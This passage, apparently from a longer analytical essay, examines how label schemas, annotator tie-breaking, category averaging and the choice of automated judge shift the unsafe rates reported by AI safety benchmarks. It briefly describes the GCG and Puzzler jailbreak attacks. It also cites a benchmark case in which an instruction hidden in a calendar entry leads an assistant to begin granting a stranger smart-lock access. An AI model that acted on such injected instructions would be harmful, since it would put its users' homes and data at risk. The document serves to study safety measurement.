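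This is a minor problem when evaluators compare two systems on the same prompts, since both face the same rubrics. It is more serious when they compare categories or benchmarks. Generic criteria don't solve that problem either, because the prompts may differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a system a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. They consider a comparison between categories meaningful if the prompts reflect what people ask a deployed system. The result shows which harm occurs at a higher rate in response to real requests, but not which safeguard is weaker in general.

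The label specifications are a partial remedy, because two teams that write rubrics from the same specification at least share a definition of the harm. The teams can also exchange a sample of responses to check whether their rubrics produce the same verdicts.

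## Does the schema change the overall unsafe rate or only the category rates?

A precedence rule can't change the overall unsafe rate if the judge has already marked each response safe or unsafe. It only moves unsafe responses from one category to another, as in the example with 100 responses.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses two taxonomies to break down the results of attacks on seven models, with requests drawn from HarmBench, a widely used safety test. Under the LinguaSafe taxonomy, "harm and misuse" had the highest success rate of the broad categories for every model, excluding one category with a single request. Under HarmBench's own categories, misinformation and cybercrime had the highest rates on average, and harassment and bullying had the lowest rate for every model. A developer could set different priorities from each breakdown, but the overall success rate is the same in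 both because no verdict changed.

The overall rate does move when the schema affects the verdicts themselves, how much each response counts, or which responses count at all.

### Split votes

Suppose five raters each give the same response one label. Two choose "safe", one chooses "hate", one "violence" and one "harassment". An evaluator who uses the most common label records the response as safe, although three of the five raters saw harm. An evaluator who first counts votes for and against "safe" records it as unsafe.

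Even when raters can tick several categories, a response that most of them consider harmful can end up with no harm label. Kou and colleagues kept a category only if a majority of raters selected it. If three of five raters saw harm but each ticked a single, different category, no category would get more than one vote.

Finer categories make this more likely because they split the votes for harm among more labels. Suppose each rater has a 60 percent chance of seeing harm in a borderline response, and those who see it pick one of three harm categories at random. At least three of five raters see harm 68 percent of the time, but at least three choose the same category only 17 percent of the time.

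Real raters don't pick categories at random, so the usual effect is smaller. Founta and colleagues had 80,000 tweets labelled, and at least three of five annotators chose the same label for about 93 percent of them. A split vote could have changed the verdict on at most the other 7 percent. That is still a large share compared with the 18.5 percent of judgments that were abusive or hateful.

The remedy is to collect the verdict separately from the category. The annotators for *AILuminate* give only a verdict, so their votes can't split among hazards.

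### Two raters and a tie-breaker

Raters can also disagree about whether a response is harmful, and the rule for settling those disagreements can change the overall unsafe rate more than any ranking of categories. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models for harms to people with disabilities, such as stereotyping or dangerous advice to a blind cook. Two annotators labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe. They agreed on 382 responses, 67 of them harmful. A fifth rater, who had not labelled any responses before, settled the other 143 and judged 57 of them harmful.

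The table shows the harm rate under four rules. Kim and colleagues report the second and third, and the other two follow from their counts.

| Rule | Harmful responses | Responses counted | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must find harm | 67 | 525 | 12.8% |
| Drop the disputed responses | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Fifth rater settles disputes | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| One annotator is enough | 210 | 525 | 40.0% |

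The rate rose from 17.5 to 23.6 percent because the fifth rater found harm in 40 percent of the disputed responses, a much higher share than among the agreed ones. Dropping disputed items therefore made the models look safer. Another fifth rater might have led to a different rate. This rater had experience in testing AI systems for failures but no lived experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues note that the rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm.

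Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate, followed by Grok-3 and Phi-4, both with and without the disputed responses. The comparison between types of disability was less stable. On agreed responses, the harm rate was 38.2 percent for prompts about vision and 12.8 percent for prompts about neurodiversity and learning. On all 525 responses, including those decided by the fifth rater, the rates were 37.3 and 17.5 percent. The vision rate is therefore about double the other, and the paper's conclusion that it is nearly triple holds only for the agreed responses.

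### Three sources of labels

*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) shows an even wider range. The dataset contains 19,422 YouTube videos from a pool selected as potentially harmful. Three sources labelled the videos: trained communication students (whom the researchers treated as domain experts), the language model GPT-4-Turbo, and crowdworkers. Each source decided whether a video was harmful and, if so, chose one or more of six categories.

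| Who must call the video harmful | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 26.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 65.2% |
| At least two of the three sources | 72.2% |
| Domain experts | 77.8% |

Whether most of the videos count as harmful therefore depends on the rule. If a harmful label from one source were enough, the harmful share could be as high as 97 percent, because all three sources agreed that a video was harmless in only 589 cases.

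Jo and Wojcieszak offer both the unanimous labels and the two-out-of-three labels as ground truth. The data don't support treating the unanimous set as the clearly harmful videos. If the three sources had labelled independently at their own rates, all three would have called about 27 percent of the videos harmful by chance (0.778 × 0.652 × 0.540), slightly more than they actually did. The crowdworkers' labels were also barely related to the experts', scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless videos. Requiring the crowdworkers to agree therefore removes many harmful videos more or less at random.

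The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The three sources' separate totals contain at least 317 more "harmful" labels than the agreement counts allow. Correcting this would probably move the shares by only one or two percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 26 and 72 percent.

*MetaHarm* avoids the split-vote problem for the overall rate because its sources gave a verdict on whether each video was harmful as well as categories. A video that two sources found harmful for different reasons still counts as harmful but gets no agreed category, so the category counts leave out some harmful videos.

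### More categories, more false alarms

Separate category checks add false alarms in the same way as extra questions in a rubric. Suppose there are 14 categories, and for each one the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses. If the errors are independent, the share of safe responses with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 0.131, or 13.1 percent.

A judge with the same error rate on a single safe-or-unsafe question would wrongly flag only 1 percent of safe responses. If 2 percent of a system's responses are truly unsafe and the judge with 14 categories catches all of them, the reported unsafe rate is 14.9 percent, and most of the flagged responses are false alarms.

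Independent errors are close to the worst case, in which errors never coincide and the total reaches 14 percent. But the same odd response often causes errors in several categories at once, and if the errors always coincide, the total stays at 1 percent. Evaluators can measure a particular judge's total by running it on responses that people have confirmed as safe.

Extra categories also give the judge more chances to catch real harm. If a response fits two categories and the judge independently has an 80 percent chance of detecting each, it catches the response 96 percent of the time. A higher unsafe rate after a switch to separate category checks could therefore mean better detection, more false alarms or both, as in GLiGuard's results.

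Lowering each check's error rate solves the problem in principle, but the required rate is hard to verify. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1 percent with 14 independent checks, each check can wrongly flag only about 0.07 percent of safe responses, or 1 in 1,400. Confirming a rate that low takes many thousands of safe examples.

### Averaging by category

Even if every verdict is correct, an overall unsafe rate calculated by averaging category rates depends on the schema. Suppose a test has 100 prompts and two categories, A and B. Seventy prompts fit only A, 10 fit only B, and 20 fit both. The system fails on 10 percent of the prompts that fit only one category and on half of those that fit both. It therefore fails on 7 + 1 + 10 = 18 prompts, for a pooled rate of 18 percent.

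| Category of the 20 overlapping prompts | Rate for A | Rate for B | Category mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17/90 = 18.9% | 1/10 = 10.0% | 14.4% |
| B | 7/70 = 10.0% | 11/30 = 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Both | 17/90 = 18.9% | 11/30 = 36.7% | 27.8% |

The category mean nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the system's responses and verdicts are identical. In a pooled rate, each prompt has a weight of 1 percent. In the category mean, each overlapping prompt has a weight of 0.56 percent if it is assigned to the large category, 1.67 percent if it is assigned to the small one, and 2.22 percent if it counts in both. The system fails most often on the overlapping prompts, so giving them more weight raises the mean.

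This can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a second system fails on 20 percent of the prompts in each of the three groups. Its pooled rate and category mean are 20 percent under every schema. The first system looks safer by pooled rate, and also by category mean if the evaluator assigns the overlap to A. It looks less safe by category mean if the evaluator assigns the overlap to B or to both categories.

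An evaluator may still have good reason to prefer the category mean. If 90 percent of the prompts are about fraud, the pooled rate mostly measures fraud, and a serious weakness on self-harm would hardly show. But an evaluator who reports the category mean also needs to publish the rule for overlapping prompts. The category mean equals the pooled rate when each prompt has one label and every category has the same number of prompts.

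A report could instead headline the rate for the worst category, but that rate also depends on how the overlap is assigned. In the example, it is 18.9 percent if the overlap goes to A and 36.7 percent otherwise. MLCommons took this approach in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), where a system's overall grade was its lowest grade in any hazard category. Five of the 13 systems tested were "high risk" overall, but only three were high risk in every category. Under this rule, adding a category can lower a system's overall grade but cannot raise it.

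### Leaving a category out

The choice of categories also affects the overall unsafe rate. In the early MLCommons test, the reference model gave unsafe responses to 3.0 percent of the prompts about sex-related crimes and to between 0.3 and 1.3 percent in each of the other six categories. The mean of the seven rates is 1.09 percent, but it would be 0.77 percent without sex-related crimes.

Precedence matters here even for a pooled rate, because an evaluator using a single-label dataset cannot remove one harm and keep the others. If the evaluator drops category A from the 100-prompt example, only the prompts labelled B remain. The unsafe rate is then 10 percent if the overlapping prompts were labelled A, and 36.7 percent if they were labelled B. With a multi-label schema, the evaluator can see which A prompts also test for B and decide whether to keep them.

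*AILuminate* lets evaluators exclude two categories, sexual content and specialized advice, because they are hazards only in some applications. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from the same organisation, covers eleven of the twelve hazards, omitting specialized advice.

"Excluding" a category can mean removing its prompts or removing its rule. Suppose a chatbot gives 240 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts, and 120 of them are unsafe only because they give advice without a disclaimer. Of those 120, 60 answer prompts from the specialized advice category, which has 1,000 prompts and no other unsafe responses, and 60 answer prompts from other categories. Removing the advice prompts leaves 180 unsafe responses out of 11,000, or 1.64 percent. Removing the disclaimer rule but keeping all the prompts leaves 120 out of 12,000, or 1 percent.

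Adding a category can reveal failures that earlier tests could not count. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three well-known benchmarks with a list of 45 risks drawn from government regulations and company policies, and found that none of the three covered automated decision-making. When Zeng and colleagues asked 22 models to decide whether a person should get a loan, most gave a decision without any caution about using it in practice. Without this category, the models' unsafe rate would have been lower even though their behaviour was the same.

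### AILuminate

*AILuminate* has 1,000 prompts for every hazard, so its unsafe rate over all prompts equals the mean of its category rates. The jailbreak benchmark is also balanced, with 24 original prompts per hazard.

The hazard grades are less reliable because they are based on the hazard in the prompt, regardless of what the response contains. The developers suggest that a future version could identify the actual hazard in each response.

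That change would make the hazard grades more informative without changing the overall score, but it would make the denominator for each hazard hard to choose. Safe responses contain no hazard, so they can't be sorted by what they contain. The developers could divide the number of responses that contain hate by all 12,000 responses, but the result would be far lower than the current hate score, which has a denominator of 1,000. They could also divide by the number of hate prompts, but then some of the counted responses would come from other prompts.

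A more recent change could affect the overall score. Under version 1.4 of the MLCommons assessment standard, as Maple and colleagues describe it, annotators rate responses for "legitimization" (roughly, making harmful conduct seem acceptable) and "enablement" (helping someone carry it out). A separate step then applies thresholds specific to each hazard to turn these ratings into a verdict, so evaluators can change a threshold without asking people to read the responses again. But if the same degree of help counts as a violation for weapons and not for a lesser crime, whether a response is unsafe can depend on the hazard assigned to it, and a precedence rule would then change the pooled rate too.

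### HELM Safety

The HELM Safety score is an average over five benchmarks, not over the six risks that Kaiyom and colleagues list. Four benchmarks cover violence and only two cover fraud, so some risks affect the score through more benchmarks than others. Replacing a benchmark could change the score a lot, but relabelling the prompts inside one would not affect it.

The score also mixes unsafe rates with other measures. BBQ, the social bias test, contributes the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and another benchmark, XSTest, also penalises refusals of harmless requests.

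To estimate the effect of equal weights, the last column of the table weights the published scores by the number of items from each benchmark. The scores are for six models in the October 2025 version, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The item counts are for the next version and come from the AIMS lab at Stanford. That version used 400 items from *HarmBench*, 999 from *BBQ* (a small sample of the full test), 995 from *Anthropic Red Team*, 450 from *XSTest* and 100 from *SimpleSafetyTests*.

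| Model | HarmBench score | Published average | Weighted by number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Weighting the benchmarks by item count doesn't reverse the order of the models, but it breaks the tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 0.14 to 0.10. The gap shrinks because HarmBench, where the models differ most, makes up 20 percent of the published average but only about 14 percent of the items. Equal weighting is arguably better, because BBQ and Anthropic Red Team would make up two-thirds of a score weighted by item count. Either way, an average of 0.84 does little to show that Grok-4 scored only 0.40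 on HarmBench.

### AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench has a single-label schema by design, because its developers wrote each of its 5,694 prompts to target one of 314 risks. These risks are grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. The main result is the refusal rate, which Zeng and colleagues define as the percentage of responses that get the top score. This rate counts each response once, whereas a mean over the four broadest categories would give more weight to prompts in the smaller ones.

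The judge, GPT-4o, gives 1 for a refusal, 0 for detailed help and 0.5 for a response that is ambiguous or doesn't engage with the request. Only a score of 1 counts as a refusal, so an ambiguous response lowers the refusal rate as much as a harmful one. The lowest-scoring model, DBRX Instruct, refused 15 percent of requests, which Zeng and colleagues equate with providing potentially harmful content nearly 85 percent of the time. That 85 percent also includes the ambiguous responses, so the true share of harmful ones may be lower.

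Yu and colleagues consider the three levels better than a binary score but object that the refusal rates have no confidence intervals. The uncertainty in the overall rate is small. Many of the prompts are reworded versions of 1,873 originals, and if only the originals are treated as independent, the best result, 89 percent, has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But each of the 314 risks has only about 18 prompts, so a refusal rate of 89 percent for a single risk would have a margin of about 14 points.

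In AIR-Bench, the category can also affect the verdict, because the judge gets different instructions for each risk. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between the judge and human raters, compared with 0.69 for an earlier benchmark that used one set of instructions throughout. This gain may justify the separate instructions, although the two figures come from different data. But when a prompt fits two risks, the verdict may depend on which one it is assigned to. For example, a request to reject loan applicants from a certain ethnic group could count as automated decision-making or as discrimination. The instructions for the first might accept a decision that comes with an adequate warning, while those for the second might not.

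### The missing experiment

No study seems to have randomly assigned annotators to different label schemas and asked them to judge the same responses. The results from *DisaBench* and *MetaHarm* come from combining existing labels in different ways. *How I Aligned Your Model* sorts the same results under two taxonomies, but the verdicts were fixed before the sorting. Founta and colleagues had 300 tweets relabelled with fewer categories to see whether agreement improved, but they didn't randomly assign annotators to the two lists.

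All of these leave out the possibility that a schema changes what annotators notice or how they answer. An annotator working through a list of 14 harms may notice a privacy violation that they would have missed if asked only whether the response was safe. An annotator who has to choose a single category for a confusing response may mark it "safe" because no category seems right. The first effect would raise the unsafe rate and the second would lower it, but arithmetic can't show how large either effect is.

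Researchers could test this by randomly dividing annotators into three groups and giving them all the same responses. One group would answer a single safe-or-unsafe question, one would choose a single category or "safe", and one would tick every category that applies. The researchers would count any vote that named a harm as "unsafe" and take each group's majority verdict on each response. Including responses that experts had already examined closely would show whether the group with the highest unsafe rate had found more real harm or only raised more false alarms.

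## Can results from different taxonomies be compared?

Giving every group of annotators the same responses to label would isolate the effect of the schema. Published safety results usually differ in much more than the schema, because each benchmark has its own prompts and judge as well as its own taxonomy. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that measurement methods have not become coherent as benchmarks have multiplied. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 safety datasets, calls current evaluation practices "highly idiosyncratic".

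The same moderation tool can score very differently on different test sets. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's tool on three sets of prompts. Its F1 was 0.79 on OpenAI's test set, 0.38 on the AEGIS2.0 test set and 0.12 on WildGuardTest, which includes disguised attacks. Part of the gap probably arises because WildGuard's data contain many requests about phishing, malware and unqualified advice, whereas the OpenAI categories that Inan and colleagues list cover only hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

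### Three ways to score a classifier on someone else's categories

Inan and colleagues faced this problem in 2023, when they compared the first Llama Guard with tools built around other taxonomies. They used three scoring methods, which can give very different results for the same classifier. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, and a classifier labels them as follows:

| Classifier's label | 10 self-harm prompts | 30 prompts with other harms | 60 harmless prompts |
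|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Another harm | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 3 | 56 |

When each prompt is scored by its highest score over any category, it counts as flagged if the classifier assigns it any harm, even the wrong one. The classifier flags 40 prompts, and 36 of them are harmful. Precision and recall are both 90 percent, so F1 is 0.90.

**One category against all else.** To score self-harm, the evaluator treats the other 90 prompts as negatives, including the 30 with other harms. The classifier labels 22 prompts as self-harm, 9 of them correctly. Recall is still 90 percent, but precision is only 41 percent, and F1 drops to 0.56.

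The evaluator now removes the 30 prompts with other harms, leaving only self-harm and harmless prompts. The classifier labels 10 prompts as self-harm, 9 of them correctly, so F1 returns to 0.90.

The last method inflates a classifier's score because it removes the prompts that are easiest to confuse with the target category. A classifier that recognised harm perfectly but labelled all of it "self-harm" would get a perfect score. If it were scored against all other prompts, its precision would be 25 percent.

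Inan and colleagues warn that this method can produce optimistic results. They used it for the competing tools because a tool with fixed categories may have none that matches the target, and then it isn't clear which of its scores to use. Llama Guard could be asked about one category at a time, so they gave it the stricter test of separating that category from everything else.

Llama Guard still led in every category of its own taxonomy, even though the lenient method helped its competitors. For prompts about illegal weapons, it scored 0.80 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.035, on a scale that combines precision and recall at every cut-off. Random guessing would score about 0.02, because weapons prompts make up about 2 percent of the data once prompts about other harms are removed. The choice of taxonomy can explain Llama Guard's lead, because OpenAI's tool had no category for weapons.

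Scores for the overall verdict show the same advantage for each tool on its own developer's prompts, but the advantage is smaller. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.764. On OpenAI's prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, which neither tool was trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.588.

### Mapping categories by hand

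Researchers often compare results from different taxonomies by mapping each taxonomy to a shared one. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) compares its guard model with other moderation tools on 17 benchmarks by mapping the categories of each tool and benchmark to six harms: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

The mapping discards a lot of detail. The BeaverTails categories for animal abuse, child abuse, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and terrorism all become illegal misconduct. The comparison leaves out categories with no counterpart, such as privacy and medical advice. Of the 45 categories in SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, 16 have no counterpart among the six harms.

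Hand mapping can also turn correct answers into errors. Llama Guard 4 and SORRY-Bench both have a category called "Violent Crimes". Tan and colleagues map Llama Guard's category to both violence and illegal misconduct, but SORRY-Bench's to illegal misconduct only. If Llama Guard correctly labels a SORRY-Bench prompt as a violent crime, that label therefore counts as one correct answer and one false alarm.

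The effect can be large enough to make a category score meaningless. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.6 out of 100 for insults, while Amazon's tool scored 49.8. The mapping puts the BeaverTails category "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" under insults, but the only Llama Guard category it puts there is defamation. So when Llama Guard correctly reports hate speech, the comparison counts it as a missed insult.

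Categories with the same name can also cover different content. Tan and colleagues define hate by the traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect. Sexuality isn't among them, so a homophobic slur is an insult under their taxonomy. The first Llama Guard taxonomy lists sexual orientation, so the same slur is classified as hate. Each classification is correct under its own taxonomy, but comparing "hate" scores would mean treating one of them as wrong.

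Broader categories reduce such conflicts. Ghosh and colleagues grouped related categories into themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the right theme. They report accuracy of up to 94 percent. Some of that accuracy comes from the grouping, because confusing two categories in the same theme no longer counts as a mistake. If all harms were in a single theme, the figure would measure only whether the model could recognise harm.

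A two-level taxonomy can keep the detail while allowing broad comparisons. Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Safety*, built one by harmonising existing benchmarks, which differ in how finely they divide harms and what they call them. They also translated datasets covering all the top-level categories into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers who reviewed a sample found no major cultural mismatches. This is encouraging for Western Europe, but the Singaporean definition of hate suggests that the finding may not hold everywhere.

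Even a perfect mapping between taxonomies would match only the topics of their categories. Inan and colleagues point out that two policies can cover the same category but allow different content within it. Under the MLCommons rules, for example, bad medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, but another benchmark with an identical category could fail the same answer.

### Relabelling everything under one scheme

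Relabelling the items avoids the need to translate old labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* presents GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. Its developers first merged categories that had different names but similar meanings, which left 19. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

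The developers kept a new label only if three language models agreed on it. Annotators decided the other 12,327 conversations, or 38 percent.

Merging categories because they occur together can combine distinct harms. Two labels may often appear together because they describe the same thing, as with the offensive and abusive tweets that Founta and colleagues studied, or because two different harms often appear in the same text, which a multi-label schema is supposed to record. Merging also hides some of the overlap. In the final data, 35 percent of the unsafe conversations have several categories, and the share must have been at least as high before the merger.

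The agreement rule can also fail if all three models misread an item in the same way. This is less likely because the models came from different companies, but any such item would go straight into the benchmark, since annotators saw only the items the models disagreed on. Having people label a random sample of the accepted items would show how often this happened.

Relabelling also discards the original policies. A ToxicChat conversation may have a different verdict in GuardZoo, so a model's GuardZoo score can't be compared with its published ToxicChat score.

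The GuardZoo results show how much an unfamiliar taxonomy affects category scores. The table gives F1 scores for three guard models before and after training on GuardZoo data. The category scores pool all 15 categories and cover only the unsafe conversations.

| Guard model | Verdict, before | Categories, before | Verdict, after | Categories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 13.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 |
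| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2 | 37.5 | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.6 | 48.4 | 90.9 | 71.1 |

Before training, Qwen3Guard was best at the verdict and ShieldGemma at the categories. Llama Guard 3 scored very low on categories, but after training it was within two points of the others. Its low score therefore came mainly from its unfamiliarity with GuardZoo's taxonomy, and was little evidence of whether it could learn to tell the harms apart.

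Datasets that share a taxonomy aren't interchangeable. The developers kept all conversations from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data out of the training set and used them as a separate test. Although these conversations were relabeled under the same 15 categories, Llama Guard 3's verdict F1 on them was only 66.1, and Qwen3Guard's was 36.9. Datasets can still differ in other ways, including the style of the prompts, how subtle the harm is and how many items are safe.

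*RedBench* also unifies existing benchmarks, combining 29,362 samples from 37 datasets under 22 risk categories and 19 domains. Each such project makes its own sources easier to compare, but comparing results across the two would still require a mapping between GuardZoo's 15 categories and RedBench's 22.

### Labelling the request or the response

Two benchmarks can use the same taxonomy and still disagree because one labels what the user wants and the other labels what the system says. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the system refuses, the request is dangerous but the response is safe. When a single label covers the whole conversation, it isn't obvious whether it describes the request or the response.

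Ghosh and colleagues had to separate the two after the fact. At least three annotators labelled each conversation as a whole, and the researchers derived a label for the prompt and one for the response:

1. The prompt gets the majority verdict on the conversation. It should count as unsafe if it contains harm or if it solicits a harmful response, even when its own wording is harmless.
2. If the annotators called the conversation safe, the response is safe too.
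3. If they called it unsafe, three language models judge the response and the majority decides. A refusal counts as safe.

When the researchers trained a guard model without step 3, so that every response inherited the verdict on its conversation, F1 for responses fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuardTest and from 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest. The scores for prompts changed by no more than 0.03. Scores for responses probably fell because the training data labelled safe replies to unsafe prompts, including refusals, as unsafe.

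The gain may be somewhat inflated. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three judges partly because their labels correlated with those of WildGuard, another guard model, and both response tests are close to WildGuard's training data. Even so, training a guard to treat refusals as harmful would be a serious error under any policy.

Step 1 can cause the opposite error. In one GuardZoo conversation, a user asks an assistant to fetch a doctor's appointment from a calendar. Someone has hidden an instruction in the calendar entry, and the assistant follows it by starting to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The user's request is innocent, but if annotators labeled the conversation unsafe, step 1 would label the request unsafe too. A guard trained on that label could learn to block people who ask about their appointments.

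BeaverTails gives each question-answer pair a single label, which complicates using it to test judges of responses. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people audit a sample of BeaverTails labels and changed a label only if all three agreed. They reversed about 15 percent of the sampled labels.

Automated judges also did much worse on BeaverTails than on XSTest. Llama Guard 4 was right on 50 percent of the BeaverTails sample and 94 percent of the XSTest sample. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI guard that takes a written policy, was right on 57 percent and 98 percent, respectively. On BeaverTails, both missed around half of the responses labelled unsafe. Some of these misses may be real errors by the judges. In other cases, a response that looks bland by itself may be unsafe as a reply to a particular question, or may break a rule that the judge's policy doesn't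 contain. For example, BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, which many safety policies lack.

Separate labels for how dangerous the information is and what the user seems to want would make these cases easier to interpret. Harmless mentions of dangerous subjects could also have their own categories. A history lesson about poison gas would then be recorded as a safe text about weapons, and evaluators could check how often a guard wrongly blocks such texts. These labels require more work, and evaluators often have to guess the intent behind a short prompt.

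### How much the judge changes the result

When two studies report different attack success rates, the difference may come from the judge rather than the attack. Suleymanov and colleagues provide unusually good data on this. They collected 850 responses, nearly all from attempts to get past a model's safeguards, had people label them under the MLCommons policy, and then ran a range of automated judges on the same responses.

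Their published error rates are enough to work out the unsafe rate each judge would have reported. The table also shows the rates for two attacks on the same model, Llama 2 7B, with 100 responses each. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Puzzler gives the model indirect clues instead of asking for the harmful content outright.

| Judge | All responses | GCG | Puzzler | Agreement with people |
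|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 40.6% | 40% | 74% | |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 40.7% | 42% | 78% | 91.9% |
| WildGuard | 47.4% | 51% | 86% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.9% | 54% | 66% | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.2% | 89% | 13% | 64.1% |
| xGuard | 50.4% | 85% | 33% | 55.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.8% | 22% | 0% | 52.5% |

The overall rate for identical responses ranges from 10 to 50 percent, and the ranking of the attacks changes too. People found Puzzler far more successful than GCG, as did the three judges that agreed with them most. A researcher who used Llama Guard 3 would have concluded that GCG almost always works and Puzzler rarely does.

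Similar overall rates can also hide large disagreements. The rates from WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are less than two points apart, but Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 189 safe responses and missed 116 unsafe ones, and many of these errors cancelled out in the total. Two studies that report the same rate with different judges therefore don't necessarily confirm each other.

Some of the disagreement is not error, because ShieldGemma's instructions covered only dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment, a narrower scope than the MLCommons policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had an advantage because its instructions followed the MLCommons taxonomy. The human labels are also uncertain, especially for Puzzler, where the annotators were unanimous on only 64 of the 100 responses.

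The DiagSafe paper by Li and colleagues cites a 2026 study in which changing the classifier moved the attack success rate by nearly 30 points. Results from Suleymanov and colleagues make a shift of that size believable. They ran three sizes of ShieldGemma with the same instructions, and the 27-billion-parameter version would have reported an unsafe rate of 36.9 percent, 27 points higher than the 9-billion version.

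How much the judges differ also depends on the category. Tan and colleagues tested six moderation tools on RabakBench, a set of Singaporean texts labelled under their own taxonomy. The table shows the range of F1 scores for each harm, leaving out tools that have no matching category.

| Harm | Tools scored | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content | 6 | 39.7 | 59.7 |
| Violence | 4 | 25.6 | 57.7 |
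| Illegal activity | 5 | 26.0 | 59.1 |
| Thoughts of self-harm | 4 | 27.2 | 61.4 |
| Discrimination | 6 | 24.5 | 72.6 |
| Insults | 6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |

The tools were closest on explicit sexual content and furthest apart on insults and discrimination. This fits the problems with the mapping, because the line between an insult and hate depends heavily on definitions. OpenAI's tool did best on violence and thoughts of self-harm, Amazon's on explicit sexual content, and the Singaporean guard on the other three categories. An evaluator who chose a judge by its average score could therefore get one that does poorly on the harm that matters most to them.

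### Comparisons that survive

Two systems can be compared safely if they answered the same prompts and the same judge applied the same policy to both, provided the judge makes similar errors on each. Comparisons across benchmarks are more trustworthy when the systems rank in the same order on every benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues report six tests of guard models, with different prompts and policies. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the 1-billion version on all six, so the larger model is very probably the better guard. WildGuard beat the 8-billion version on five tests and lost on OpenAI's data. That result favors WildGuard only if the buyer's policy resembles the policies in the five tests it won.

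Verdicts are generally more comparable across taxonomies than categories are, but only for harms that both taxonomies cover. When Ghosh and colleagues added nine finer categories, including malware and fraud, to their guard's taxonomy, the guard's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on XSTest responses and fell from 0.79 to 0.76 on OpenAI's prompts. A guard that correctly flags malware gets no credit on a test whose policy doesn't mention malware, and may lose points.

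Unsafe rates from two benchmarks can't be compared directly, but if the benchmarks publish their responses, evaluators can find out where the difference comes from without new prompts or annotators. Suppose a chatbot has an unsafe rate of 20 percent on benchmark A and 35 percent on benchmark B. Someone runs B's judge, with B's policy, on the stored responses from A and gets 30 percent. Ten of the 15 points then come from the judge and policy, and the other five from the prompts. Running A's judge, with A's policy, on B's responses might give a different split, because a strict policy matters more for some prompts than for others. Both calculations are therefore worth reporting.

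## Do annotators disagree because of the labels or because of their values?

Swapping judges between two benchmarks shows how much the judges contribute to a gap in results. But developers train and check most judges against human labels, and annotators often disagree on those labels.

Annotators may disagree because categories overlap or definitions leave gaps, so two people who both want to follow the policy read it differently. If that is the cause, clearer guidelines should raise agreement, and the choice of annotators shouldn't matter much. Or they may disagree because they hold different values. A devout annotator and a secular one may both understand a rule about religious insults and still disagree about whether a joke does any harm. In that case, disagreement should correlate with annotators' backgrounds or beliefs and persist even with clearer guidelines.

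The prediction about guidelines is a weaker test than it looks, because people with different values can apply the same rule. If a policy bans every use of a slur, raters who consider some uses harmless can still enforce the ban. High agreement under clear guidelines shows that raters can follow the policy, but not whether they think it is right.

### Guidelines that prescribe one reading

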